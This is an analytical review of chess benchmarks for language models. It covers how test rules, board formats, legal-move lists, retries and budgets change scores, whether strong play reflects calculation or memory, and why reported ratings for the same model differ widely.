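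The other reason is consistency. A player that blunders on every tenth move will lose to any competent opponent, even though the same failure rate on puzzles would be an excellent score. LLM Chess reports blunder rates for o4-mini of 4.2% at medium effort and 11.2% at low effort. If blunders were independent, the model would get through 40 moves without one in about 18% of its games at medium effort and less than 1% at low effort.

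## How much do the rules of the test change the score?

The designer of a chess test decides how to present the board to the model, whether to list the legal moves, how many errors to allow and how much the model may write before it answers. These choices can change a model's score as much as a large increase in reasoning effort does.

### Ten versions of LLM Chess

Kolasani and colleagues ran o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at low effort, through the standard version of LLM Chess and nine variants. In each version, each model played 30 games against the random player. In the standard version, the model sees the board and the legal moves only if it asks for them. These are the scores in per cent, with draws as half a point:

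| Version | o4-mini (low) | Grok 3 Mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3 | 61.7 |
| Board always in the prompt | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 93.3 | 68.3 |
| Both in the prompt, so `make_move` is the only action | 96.7 | 71.7 |
| Board drawn with letters instead of chess symbols | 88.3 | 63.3 |
| Board as FEN | 95.0 | 63.3 |
| Model plays White | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| Earlier moves in the prompt | 76.7 | 75.0 |
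| Earlier moves in the prompt, `make_move` only | 95.0 | 66.7 |
| No list of legal moves, board as FEN | 86.7 | 36.7 |

With 30 games per version, two scores must differ by roughly 10 to 13 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. o4-mini's gain of 23.4 points with `make_move` alone is well beyond that, but Grok's gain of 10 could be due to chance.

At high effort in the standard version, o4-mini scored 96%, so putting the board and the legal moves in the prompt helped the low-effort model about as much as the extra reasoning did. High effort costs five times as much per game. By the Elo formula, scores of 73.3% and 96.7% against the same opponent are about 410 rating points apart.

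Kolasani and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to choose the actions they need. But o4-mini lost points in the standard version mainly through draws, not forfeits, so the simpler version must have helped it win more games. One possible reason is that a model in the standard version can move without looking at the board. Another is that it receives the information in pieces, and any reasoning it does after seeing the board may be gone by the time it chooses a move.

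The board format made a large difference to o4-mini's score and almost none to Grok's. The letter diagram contains the same information as the standard one, so o4-mini's 15-point gain must come from the characters used, unless it is due to chance. FEN also adds castling rights and en passant, so its effect could come from the format, the added information, or both.

Adding the earlier moves raised Grok's score by 13.3 points and cut its blunder rate from 9.1% to 3.5%. But when `make_move` was the only action, adding the earlier moves lowered Grok's score from 71.7% to 66.7%. With 18 comparisons against the standard version, about one should look significant by chance, and Grok's 13.3-point gain may be that one.

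#### The wrong baseline for the test without legal moves

Without a list of legal moves, o4-mini's score rises from 73.3% to 86.7%, so at first sight it seems to play better. Kolasani and colleagues draw this conclusion in the main text of their paper and suggest that some models may do better by relying on their own reasoning.

However, this version changes two things. A model without the list couldn't work out every legal move from the standard diagram, so Kolasani and colleagues replaced it with FEN, which had already raised o4-mini's score by itself. The fair comparison, which they make in an appendix, is with the FEN version:

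```
               total change      switch to FEN     removing the list
o4-mini        73.3 → 86.7   =       +21.7       +       (−8.3)
Grok 3 Mini    61.7 → 36.7   =        +1.6       +      (−26.6)
```

Both models did worse without the list, but only Grok's drop is too large to be chance. The comparison may understate the list's value, because removing the list also leaves the model with one fewer action, and having fewer actions seems to help. A cleaner test would offer only `make_move`, put the FEN in the prompt, and add the list in half of the games.

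### What does an illegal move cost?

Suppose a model gives an illegal or unreadable answer 5% of the time and needs 40 moves to finish a game. If the first error forfeits the game, its chance of finishing is

```
0.95^40 ≈ 0.13
```

If it has three attempts at each move and its errors are independent, it forfeits only when it fails three times in a row:

```
(1 − 0.05³)^40 ≈ 0.995
```

The rule on illegal moves can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose this model plays a weaker model that never makes an illegal move, and wins 90% of the games it finishes. It would win about 12% of all games under the strict rule and about 90% with three attempts.

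The second calculation is too optimistic, because a model that has misread the board once will probably misread it again. The chance of finishing falls quickly if errors repeat:

| Rule | Chance that a retry also fails | Chance of finishing 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| First error forfeits | – | 13% |
| Three attempts | 5% (independent errors) | 99.5% |
| Three attempts | 50% | 60% |
| Three attempts | 80% | 27% |

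In ChessArena, Liu and colleagues allow five retries, so a player forfeits after six failures in a row. Without a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 failed on 28.2% of its attempts in Blitz mode. If those failures were independent, six in a row would happen about once in 2,000 moves. GPT-4.1 played about 1,800 moves, so it would have forfeited about one game, but it forfeited 34. Its errors must have been concentrated in certain positions, where retrying seldom helped.

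o3's errors were different. It failed on more than half of its attempts in Standard mode, but nearly all of these failures were answers in the wrong format. Independent errors would have produced about 11 forfeits, and it had six. A reminder of the format evidently helps a model that knows its move but has written it badly, whereas a model that has lost track of the board needs new information. The error message in LLM Chess supplies some, since it includes the FEN, so its three attempts may be worth more than three attempts with a bare rejection.

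### What happens without written reasoning, or without a board?

ChessArena's Bullet mode forbids written reasoning, and its Blindfold mode gives the moves as a conversation instead of a board. These are the ratings of four models with a list of legal moves:

| Model | Blitz | Bullet | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1686 | 1583 | 1699 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1654 | 1452 | 1625 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1553 | 1382 | 1437 |
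| Qwen3-235B | 1483 | 1369 | – |

Forbidding written reasoning lowered these models' scores by about 150 points on average. Most of the individual drops are within the margin of error, but all four models scored lower, and together the drops are too large to be chance. On fixed test positions, however, GPT-4.1 chose about equally good moves in both modes, with a Move Advantage Rate of +20.8% in Bullet and +20.5% in Blitz. The same measure fell from +29.0% to +4.5% for Qwen3-235B. The value of written reasoning thus varies a great deal between models, and GPT-4.1 apparently gained little from it when it had the list.

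Taking away the board made no measurable difference to GPT-4.1 when it still had the list of legal moves, but that list reveals much of the position. If it includes b8a6 and b8c6, for example, there must be a knight on b8. Without the list, GPT-4.1's rating was 386 points lower in Blindfold than in Blitz, and the rating of Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, was 467 points lower in Blindfold than in Standard.

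Liu and colleagues also asked two reasoning models to write out the board after 100 such conversations. DeepSeek-R1 got five boards right and Doubao got one. The same two models often found a legal move in shorter games. Their legal moves came after about 70 turns of conversation on average, and their illegal ones after 112. For GPT-4.1, length made no difference to whether its moves were legal, perhaps because it often answered without trying to reconstruct the board. In one game, it had just moved a bishop to h3, and it answered h3e6, moving the same bishop again.

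### Unequal budgets

#### Tokens

ChessArena lets models without extended reasoning write up to 4,096 tokens per answer and reasoning models up to 16,384. The larger allowance is reasonable, but the leaderboard therefore compares models with different token limits. A cap can also make long reasoning look like a formatting error, because the parser finds no move if the answer is cut off before giving one. In Standard mode, unreadable answers made up 51% of o3's attempts and about 30% of DeepSeek-R1's. Some of these may have been cut off, which a tester could check by counting how many stopped exactly at the cap.

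In LLM Chess, the prompt has a similar effect. Its instruction to "Respond with the action" leaves a model without built-in reasoning little room to think. GPT-4.1 wrote 19 tokens per move and Qwen2.5-Max wrote six, hardly more than the commands themselves, while o3 at low effort wrote 1,928. ChessArena's Blitz prompt invites the model to reason at any length. Part of the large gap between reasoning models and others in LLM Chess may therefore come from the instructions. Running GPT-4.1 in LLM Chess with a prompt that invites it to think first would show how large that part is.

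#### Time

More reasoning can also cost a model games if it runs into a time limit. LLM Chess allows ten minutes per call, and only OpenAI's reasoning models regularly exceeded that. The obvious remedy is a longer limit, but it didn't work for o4-mini at high effort against Dragon's level 2:

| Time limit | Games | Ended by a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 | 8 |
| 20 minutes | 29 | 7 |
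| 60 minutes | 6 | 4 |

If the model had merely been slow, giving it six times as long should have let it finish most of these games. Kolasani and colleagues suspect that some positions trigger a failure in the model, but also mention OpenAI's servers as a likely cause. A server fault doesn't reflect the model's chess ability, so whether these games should count as losses depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a model for a live service would want to count them, while a researcher studying planning would not.

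#### Temperature

Sampling temperature controls how much chance there is in a model's choice of words. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose it gives one move a probability of 60% and another 40%, and treat each move as a single token:

| Temperature | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
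| 0.3 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |

LLM Chess uses a default temperature of 0.3. ChessArena uses 0.2, which Liu and colleagues chose because the models did best at that setting. A low temperature prevents many accidental errors, but it also makes a model more likely to repeat a wrong answer when it retries. The setting varies by model. OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept a temperature, and DeepSeek recommends 0.6 for R1.

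#### Money

Models can also be compared by cost. An average game cost $0.20 with GPT-4.1 and $8.17 with o3 at low effort, so about 40 games with GPT-4.1 cost as much as one with o3. But cost per game is a misleading measure of efficiency when games end early. DeepSeek-R1's games cost $0.94 on average, partly because more than half of them ended in a forfeit.

No single budget is fair in every respect. Equal token limits favour models that write concisely, equal time limits favour those on fast servers, and equal spending limits favour those with low prices. Testing each model at several budgets avoids having to choose, but it is too expensive for most benchmarks.

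### The case of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

The best-known example of a prompt changing a chess score dates from September 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of replying in a chat. Users soon noticed that it could play chess, although the more advanced GPT-4 had trouble finishing a game without making an illegal move.

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave a language model the start of a PGN file and had it supply the next move. The header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, and was followed by the moves so far. The model never produced an invalid move in at least a few thousand moves. The closest it came was after an opponent castled kingside, written O-O, when the model added "-O" and turned the move into queenside castling. This happened because the prompt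 had no space after the last move, and adding one fixed the problem.

In *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), Acher tried to reproduce a Twitter claim that the model played at a rating of about 1800, and got about 1750. Ruoss and colleagues later measured 1755, but on a different scale, so the close agreement is partly luck.

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes an earlier, less dramatic case, in which ChatGPT played far more legally when given a special prompt. The effect was large for GPT-3.5. The author remembered seeing a similar effect with GPT-4 a few months before, but when he tried again, the model could play legally for a long time without the prompt. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, which is a reason to record the exact version.

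#### Which explanations hold up?

In November 2024, the blogger dynomight had a range of models play Stockfish on a low setting. *Rauno's Shortform* gives the number of models as 13. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that nearly all of them did badly, with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the one surprising exception. Newer chat models thus lost to an opponent that an older, cheaper model could play well against.

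Carlini's experiments from the year before make it very unlikely that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine, as one reader offered to bet. He took puzzle positions from real games and used a program to construct legal but absurd sequences of moves that led to the same positions. The model solved only half as many puzzles after the absurd sequences. An engine would have played equally well after either, since the best move depends almost entirely on where the pieces are, not how they got there. The model also brought out its own king in reply to a joke opening in which White brings out the king on move two. People who play this opening online often do the same, but no strong engine would.

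Carlini suggests two reasons for the drop. The model may infer from bad moves that the players are weak and continue in the same style, or the strange sequence may make it lose track of the board. Rewriting the sequences to be strange but free of blunders would help separate the two explanations.

A follow-up by dynomight a week later provides good evidence against another explanation, that training a model to chat destroys its ability to play. Willison (2024) recounts in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that the chat model GPT-4o came close to the older model's level when the prompt included three examples and the model had to repeat all the moves of the game before adding a new one. Repeating the moves recreates something like a PGN record inside the answer, so the next move again continues a text. Three examples are too few to teach a model chess, so GPT-4o must have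 kept much of the ability.

Evidence from fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. In the comments on the first post, dynomight discusses a message from an OpenAI employee and takes it to mean that training GPT-3.5's chat version on 100 examples brought it up to the level of the instruct version. That many examples could teach it a format, but they are also far too few to teach it the game.

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI trained its models on an unusually large number of good chess games. This is compatible with the format's effect, because a model can only continue game records well if it has learned from them. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated above 1800, but has not published the equivalent details for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The best current explanation is that the models learned to play from these games, but the chat format made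 it hard for them to use that ability.

Later results fit this account, though the effect has become smaller. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 chat model, positions in FEN with the earlier moves in different forms. Without a list of legal moves, 75.4% of its answers were legal when the history was in PGN, 70.2% when it was a list of UCI moves, and 68.4% when there was none. The share of top moves was also highest with PGN, at 34.5%, compared with 26.2% for UCI moves and 28.4% for no history. The older chat models could not handle the agent format. All four chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in LLM Chess forfeited every game, while a related text-completion model had played at about 1750 from a game record. The chat versions' score of zero is therefore poor evidence of how much chess they had learned.

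### Should a model get a list of legal moves?

Kolasani and colleagues give models the list of legal moves for practical reasons. Without it, many models would forfeit almost every game, and their scores would be too similar to distinguish good planners from bad ones. The list also separates choosing a good move from knowing which moves are legal, and it makes the comparison with the random player fairer, because the random player always has the list.

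The argument against giving models a list of legal moves is that knowing which moves are legal is a large part of what chess can test. *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026) argues that models can write plausible moves and still not know where the pieces are a few dozen moves into a game. Chess has fixed rules, a small board and a huge number of published games, so a model that can't keep track of a chess position is unlikely to keep track of less orderly situations. On this view, losing track of the position is the most important failure, and the list hides it.

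The failed reconstructions in ChessArena support this argument for games without a board. They don't support it as a general claim about reading positions, because o3 and Doubao made almost no errors when listing a piece's legal moves from a FEN. A test that provides the FEN but no list of legal moves therefore measures something different from one that provides only the moves played.

The list can also make a model play worse. On ChessArena's 1,008 puzzles, some models did better without it:

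| Model | Solved with the list | Solved without the list |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 10.5% | 3.4% |

The gains for GPT-4.1 and Gemini are too large to be chance. Liu and colleagues think that some models pick from the list of legal moves without analysing the position, but their example is weak. In a standard opening where White should recapture a pawn, Qwen3-235B immediately pushed another pawn when it had the list. Without the list, it wrote a long analysis and developed a bishop. Liu and colleagues consider the bishop move better, but neither move recaptures the pawn. The puzzle results are stronger evidence, as is the finding that GPT-4.1, when given the list, chose equally good moves with and without written reasoning. dynomight also found that a list of legal moves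 made play worse.

The list of legal moves still helped in full games. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating was 1819 with the list and 1616 without it, and GPT-4.1's rating in Blitz mode was 1686 with it and 1623 without it. A player who fails to find a legal move loses the whole game, while one who misses a combination may lose half a point. These gaps may understate the value of the list, because GPT-4.1 without it won 53 games by forfeit, so many of its opponents probably had no list either.

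A tester could go further and restrict the model's output to legal moves. That would remove forfeits, but a model that can't track where the pieces are would then look like one that just plays badly.

The list of legal moves is most useful for comparing weak models. On fixed positions, o3's Move Advantage Rate was +80.1% with the list and +80.2% without it, while Qwen3-8B-Chess's rate fell from +41.1% with the list to −1.2% without it. For models at o3's level or above, testers can leave out the list and lose little information about strategy. For weaker models, running both versions with the same board format separately measures how much a model depends on being told which moves are legal.

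## Does strong play come from calculation or from memory?

Language models learn from text that contains millions of chess games, along with opening guides, endgame manuals and solved puzzles. Tang drew more than 13 million positions and their best moves from Lichess's public puzzle database to train a small chess model. A good move may therefore come from remembering the same position, from recognising a familiar pattern in a new one, or from calculation, which means working through possible moves and replies. Testers can't tell which from the move alone, so they have to change the position, the prompt or the training.

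### Are there too many positions to memorise?

Kolasani et al. and Liu et al. both argue that chess has too many positions for memory to matter much. Liu et al. put the number at about 10^47 and write that this "virtually eliminates data contamination concerns". No model could store more than a tiny fraction of those positions.

The argument works for whole middlegames but not for openings, which thousands of games share. It also fails for endings with few pieces. A king and queen against a lone king can stand on the board in at most

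```
64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways
```

and the winning method is much the same in all of them. Recurring patterns are a further exception. In a back-rank mate, a rook or queen checks a king that its own pawns have hemmed in. The rest of the board can vary enormously without changing the solution, so a model can find the mate in a position it has never seen.

On Lichess puzzles, o3 solved nearly all of the easiest and very few of the hardest. This suggests that it wasn't simply remembering the answers, even though published puzzles are the easiest material to memorise, because difficulty should then have mattered much less.

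### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* compares models on three sets of 500 positions. The first set contains familiar positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in Lichess's database of master games. The second contains positions reached after ten random moves by each side, excluding any in the database. For the third, a program puts both kings and up to ten more pieces per side on random squares. These random placements satisfy basic validity rules, but hardly any could arise in a real game.

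Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and GPT-5 ran at two. Stockfish measured how many centipawns each move lost, up to 1,000, and an illegal move also counted as 1,000. Some of the GPT-5 losses below follow from the published percentages:

| Positions | Illegal moves, Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 | Average loss, GPT-5 (minimal effort) | Average loss, GPT-5 (moderate effort) |
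|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 2.2% | 51 | 12 |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% | 493 | 72 |
| Random placement | 51.6% | 72.0% | 846 | 299 |

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. The study treats the illegal moves as its best evidence of a failure to generalise, since the rules are the same in every position. Claude's figures overstate this failure because nearly half of its errors were answers in an invalid format. Gemini made almost no format errors, so the rise in its error rate from 0.2% to 51.6% is better evidence.

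However, unfamiliar positions may also be harder. Randomly placed queens and rooks probably give check more often than pieces in an opening do, and a player in check has few legal moves. But the number of pieces can't explain the errors. In ChessArena, 5.5% of attempts were illegal when the board was nearly full and 1.6% when at most 12 pieces remained. The random positions have at most 22 pieces, so by that measure they should have been easier than the openings. This comparison is only a rough guide, because most ChessArena players had a list of legal moves.

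Move quality is a less reliable sign of memory. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing itself, lost 3.9 centipawns per move on its best set of positions and 53.7 on its worst, a ratio of about 14. GPT-5's ratio at minimal effort was 16. Much of GPT-5's decline may therefore reflect the positions themselves, although random placements are also unlike anything in Leela's training. Comparing the models with a random player partly corrects for differences between positions. When the study excluded illegal moves, GPT-5 at minimal effort lost about a quarter as much as the random player in familiar positions, but did no better than that player in positions with randomly placed pieces.

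#### What extra reasoning changed

At minimal effort, at least 70% of GPT-5's moves in positions with randomly placed pieces were illegal. At moderate effort, the share must have been below 30%, because each illegal move counts as 1,000 in the average, which was only 299. Memory of similar positions is unlikely to explain such an improvement. GPT-5 must have been able to apply the rules in unfamiliar positions, but needed more reasoning than minimal effort allowed.

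The study draws a less favourable conclusion, that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. It divides the percentage improvement by the number of tokens GPT-5 wrote, and finds that 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions but by only 3.8% in randomly placed ones. In centipawns, the order is different:

| Positions | Tokens per move | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
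| Familiar | 3,426 | 40 | 12 |
| After random moves | 11,800 | 420 | 36 |
| Random placement | 16,953 | 547 | 32 |

The study bases its conclusion on percentages because the starting losses were so different, which is reasonable. But the conclusion reverses with the choice of scale, so it is weak evidence about how reasoning works.

### Turning the board around

Another approach changes how a position looks but not how hard it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao et al., 2025) asked six models to evaluate pairs of positions in centipawns. A player that judged only the relations between the pieces would give both positions in a pair the same value, or opposite values after a colour swap.

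| Change | What it holds constant | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour swap, with the board flipped from top to bottom | Every move has an exact counterpart for the other side | Which side has the advantage, and the order of the FEN |
| Left–right mirror | Relations between pieces, and the direction of the pawns | The kings' usual side of the board; castling rights disappeared in 349 of 500 pairs |
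| Half-turn of a position without pawns | Relations between pieces | Each side's pieces move to the opponent's end; castling rights disappeared in 223 of 500 pairs |
| FEN rewritten as a description | The whole position | Only the wording |

Hu and colleagues checked the first three kinds of pair with Stockfish and kept only the pairs whose two evaluations nearly agreed. This limits the effect of losing the right to castle.

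The half-turn caused by far the most trouble. Depending on the model, only 1.6% to 10.6% of pairs received two ordinary evaluations within 300 centipawns of each other. The models declined to evaluate 12% of the original positions and 46% of the rotated ones, usually because they considered the position illegal. In 818 cases they wrongly reported that one side had more than one king. The lack of pawns can't explain the increase, since the originals had none either. The models were evidently misreading the rotated FEN, in which White's king usually appears near the beginning instead of near the end.

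The models' evaluations were more consistent under the other changes but still varied. After a colour swap, the average gap between ordinary evaluations ranged from 199 centipawns for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 786 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rewriting the FEN as a description had the least effect, with 97.4% of GPT-5.1's paired evaluations within 300 centipawns of each other. But that test used positions from early in real games, where the sides are usually close to level, so a model that rated every position "roughly equal" would also look consistent.

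Hu and colleagues also gave the models 500 illegal positions, such as boards with two white kings, and told them not to evaluate positions that broke the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0%, GPT-5.1 90.0% and DeepSeek Chat only 44.2%. Across all six models, the rejection rate was 73%. But the models also refused to evaluate 46% of the legal rotated positions, which suggests that they rejected boards partly for looking strange.

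These failures show that the models' evaluations depend heavily on how a position is written, but not that reasoning models' play does. Five of the six models answered without extended reasoning, and the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a small model. Judging a position is also a different task from choosing a move, since a player can misjudge an advantage by three pawns and still find the best move.

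#### Shuffling the starting pieces

Chess960 is a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. It removes most of the value of memorised openings but keeps the same pieces and a fairly even start. Castling follows special rules, and a model could also lose points by misunderstanding them. Many positions later in the game look like ordinary chess, so familiar patterns still help.

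Schultz and colleagues' specialist model also played Chess960, and adding search made it stronger there, but this is weak evidence about general-purpose models. A direct test would have one reasoning model play the same engine from standard and shuffled starting positions, and compare the scores.

### High puzzle scores without written reasoning

A model can do well in unfamiliar positions without writing out its calculations. Tang trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model, to read a position and immediately write the best move, and removed the test positions from its training data. The version trained on Lichess puzzles found the right move in 81.7% of positions from mates in one, two or three, and 98.5% of its moves were legal. ChessGPT, a general language model that other researchers had trained further on chess, found the right move in 27.9%, though it is more than 100 times as large.

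On a wider range of puzzles, a second version of KinGPT got about 70% of first moves right. C1-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, got roughly half right, though on a different sample. Tang concludes that high puzzle scores largely reflect pattern-matching. KinGPT shows that a model can reach such scores without written reasoning, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer had shown for full games. This doesn't show that larger models reach their scores the same way.

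A third version of KinGPT learned only from games between Stockfish and weakened copies of itself. On puzzles, it found 2.2% of the right moves, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. It trained on about 55,000 positions, compared with 13 million for the puzzle version, so the experiment can't show how much of its poor performance came from training on games instead of puzzles and how much from having less data.

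Tang's brittleness tests changed the prompt but not the positions. One test added the number of moves needed to force checkmate, a true hint that should not make legal moves harder to find. Yet the share of legal moves fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama 3B, the general model that ChessGPT started from, while it rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMa 3B, a model of similar size. ChessGPT's accuracy rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%, although its developers had reported a jump from 26.5% to 71.4% with a similar hint.

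Tang also gave the models ten attempts, with a program that rejected bad moves and listed legal alternatives. RedPajama's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 21.2%. But ten random guesses among 30 legal moves would include the one right answer about 30% of the time, so the gain isn't evidence that the feedback helped the model calculate.

All the language models in these tests were small, and none was a leading reasoning model. The results are a reason for caution about specialist models and puzzle benchmarks, but they provide little direct evidence of how a model such as o3 plays.

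### What chess training did to Qwen3-8B

A developer can also raise a chess score by training for it. The experiment by Liu and colleagues with the small model Qwen3-8B shows how much of the improvement carries over to other tasks:

| Test | Before chess training | After |
|---|---|---|
| ChessArena rating, with legal moves listed | 1335 | 1776 |
| Legal moves on test positions, without a list | 9.8% | 87.6% |
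| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 25.9 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| CruxEval (predicting what code does) | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 85.2 | 83.6 |

The model learned a good deal about the rules but still played poorly without a list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may depend on memorisation rather than strategic understanding.

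Outside chess, the trained model clearly improved only on logic puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. It worked through the clues more systematically and checked its answers, which would help with any puzzle of this kind. But its training included thousands of worked chess answers by stronger models, so it may have picked up these habits from their writing rather than from chess.

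The chess examples raised the logic score even when the reward-based training that followed used mathematics instead of chess. Liu and colleagues measured a score of 42.4 with the examples and 28.0 without them. To find out whether chess itself mattered, they would need to repeat the experiment with worked answers by the same stronger models on another subject.

Targeted training also makes chess a weaker sign of general reasoning. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between chess and LiveCodeBench scores across the models in LLM Chess, so a good chess result is some evidence of programming ability for models without targeted chess training. After chess training, Qwen3-8B gained 441 rating points in ChessArena but did not improve on LiveCodeBench. Unless developers disclose how much chess training a model had, outsiders can't tell whether a high rating reflects general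 ability or practice at the game.

### How far do reasoning models calculate?

One reading of the evidence is that language models mostly match patterns, and that written reasoning helps them retrieve what they have learned. Models made far more illegal moves on unfamiliar boards and misread rotated positions, which supports this reading. Even with moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost 25 times as much per move in randomly placed positions as in familiar ones.

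The other reading is that reasoning models do calculate, but less reliably in unfamiliar positions. GPT-5's large improvement with more effort supports this, as does o3's perfect record against the random player at medium effort. Random moves soon take a game out of known openings, so o3 must have handled many new positions, although it could ask for the legal moves and its opponent was very weak. More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of Epoch AI's specially generated puzzles. It can't have remembered those positions, but KinGPT's results show that recognising patterns can also solve new puzzles.

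A model's written reasoning isn't enough to show whether it calculated a move or remembered it. Tang cites an experiment in which models did as well or better after researchers replaced the reasoning with incorrect or incoherent text. A plausible line of analysis may therefore have little to do with how the model chose its move.

Reasoning models probably do calculate, because memory alone doesn't explain why more reasoning effort made so many more of their moves legal on boards unlike any in real games. Familiarity still helps them a great deal, and most of the evidence for pure pattern-matching comes from models that were given little or no chance to reason. The strongest test of reasoning on altered positions used GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so it is uncertain how large the gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions is in current models. *Disentangling generalization and memorization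 in large language models using chess* proposes a better test, using rare positions that can arise in real games and match familiar ones in material and number of legal moves. Running it at several levels of reasoning effort would show how much of the gap calculation can close.

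## Why does the same model get very different chess ratings?

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a chess rating of 2201 in an October 2026 paper by Bhaskar and colleagues, who compared it with their own chess model, QUEEN. In July, its rating on ChessBench, a benchmark of language models' chess, was 1149. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1149 would score about one point in 430 games against a player rated 2201.

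Ratings from other tests fall in between or near the top. In April, the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as the new leader of Kaggle Game Arena's chess ranking, with a rating of 1415. Later that month, it listed the model as the leader of another ranking, the AI Chess Leaderboard, with 1869. A public leaderboard that uses Lichess's rating scale for slow games puts the model at 2178.

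| | Bhaskar and colleagues | Lichess-scale leaderboard | Kaggle Game Arena | ChessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 2178 | 1415 | 1149 |
| A GPT-5 series model | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2071 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1587 | – | GPT-5.5: 1119 |
| Date | October 2026 | Late 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Opponents | Eight engines | Maia networks, the engine Eubos, the random player and other language models | Other language models | Not given |
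| Games | 32 per model | Gemini 18, Sol 23 | At least 40 per pair of models in 2025 | Not given |
| Scale | Lichess blitz | Lichess classical | The pool's own | Not given |
| What the model sees | Current and earlier positions in FEN | FEN, a diagram, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning | Text only | Not given |
| List of legal moves | No | No | No | Not given |
| After an illegal move | Not stated | One retry, then a forfeit | The model can lose the game | Not given |
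| Reasoning effort | High | High | Not given | Not given |

The Kaggle conditions are those the organisers described to Chessdom in 2025. The April figures cover only the new leader and the model it displaced, both from Google.

The ChessBench column has little detail because its source, *ChessBench* (2026), a six-page critique of the benchmark of the same name, gives ratings and two other scores but almost nothing about how the games were played. According to *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a post on a York University site, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the summary, at first disputed the post's main claim, and accepted it only after repeated pushback. The ratings may well be accurate, but the interpretation needs checking against other evidence.

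### How Gemini got 2201

Bhaskar and colleagues had every system play four games against each of eight engines. Two of the four began with 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 and two with 1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6, and the system played each opening once as White and once as Black. Both openings are among the most common in chess, so a language model starts from familiar positions.

The last two columns below use the Elo formula for a player with Gemini's rating. They show the player's expected points from the four games and how much each opponent contributes to the precision of the rating.

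| Opponent | Positions searched per move | Rating | Expected points | Share of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 10 | 1978 | 3.1 | 18% |
| Maia-2200 | 1 | 2037 | 2.9 | 21% |
| Stockfish | 100 | 2085 | 2.6 | 24% |
| TinyGyal-8 | 10,000 | 2422 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Stockfish | 1,000 | 2597 | 0.4 | 9% |
| 11258-16x2-se-4 | 10,000 | 2689 | 0.2 | 6% |
| Stockfish | 3,000 | 2838 | 0.1 | 3% |
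| 11258-24x3-se | 10,000 | 2865 | 0.1 | 2% |

The published ratings fit the maximum-likelihood method. QUEEN's 2697 corresponds to 22 points out of 32, GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071 to 7.5, and the 1822 of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, to 3. Gemini's 2201 corresponds to 10.3 points, which isn't a possible total, so there may be a small error somewhere. The rating would barely change, since 10 points would give 2187 and 10.5 would give 2209.

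The sampling error matters much more. Bhaskar and colleagues report no margins of error, but the usual formula gives about ±175 points for Gemini and ±177 for Sol. The 130 points between them could easily be chance, while QUEEN's lead of almost 500 over Gemini could not. They played so few games because a game with Sol at high effort often cost more than $15. Narrowing Sol's margin to ±50 would take about 400 games and cost about $6,000.

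Errors in the opponents' ratings also affect the result. Bhaskar and colleagues set the scale using the known Lichess strength of Leela networks. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) objects that QUEEN itself contains a Leela network, so it is rated on a scale calibrated with engines of the same family. This is a fair objection to treating QUEEN's 2697 as an absolute rating. Gemini's rating depends most on its four weakest opponents, which supply about 80% of the information. If all four were 100 points weaker than their assigned ratings, Gemini's rating would fall by about 80 points.

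Novaknown also wrongly calls the scale the standard one in chess. Bhaskar and colleagues compare their results with Lichess blitz ratings, where the median FIDE Master is rated 2470 and the median grandmaster 2730. Gemini's rating of 2201 is therefore well below master level on that site.

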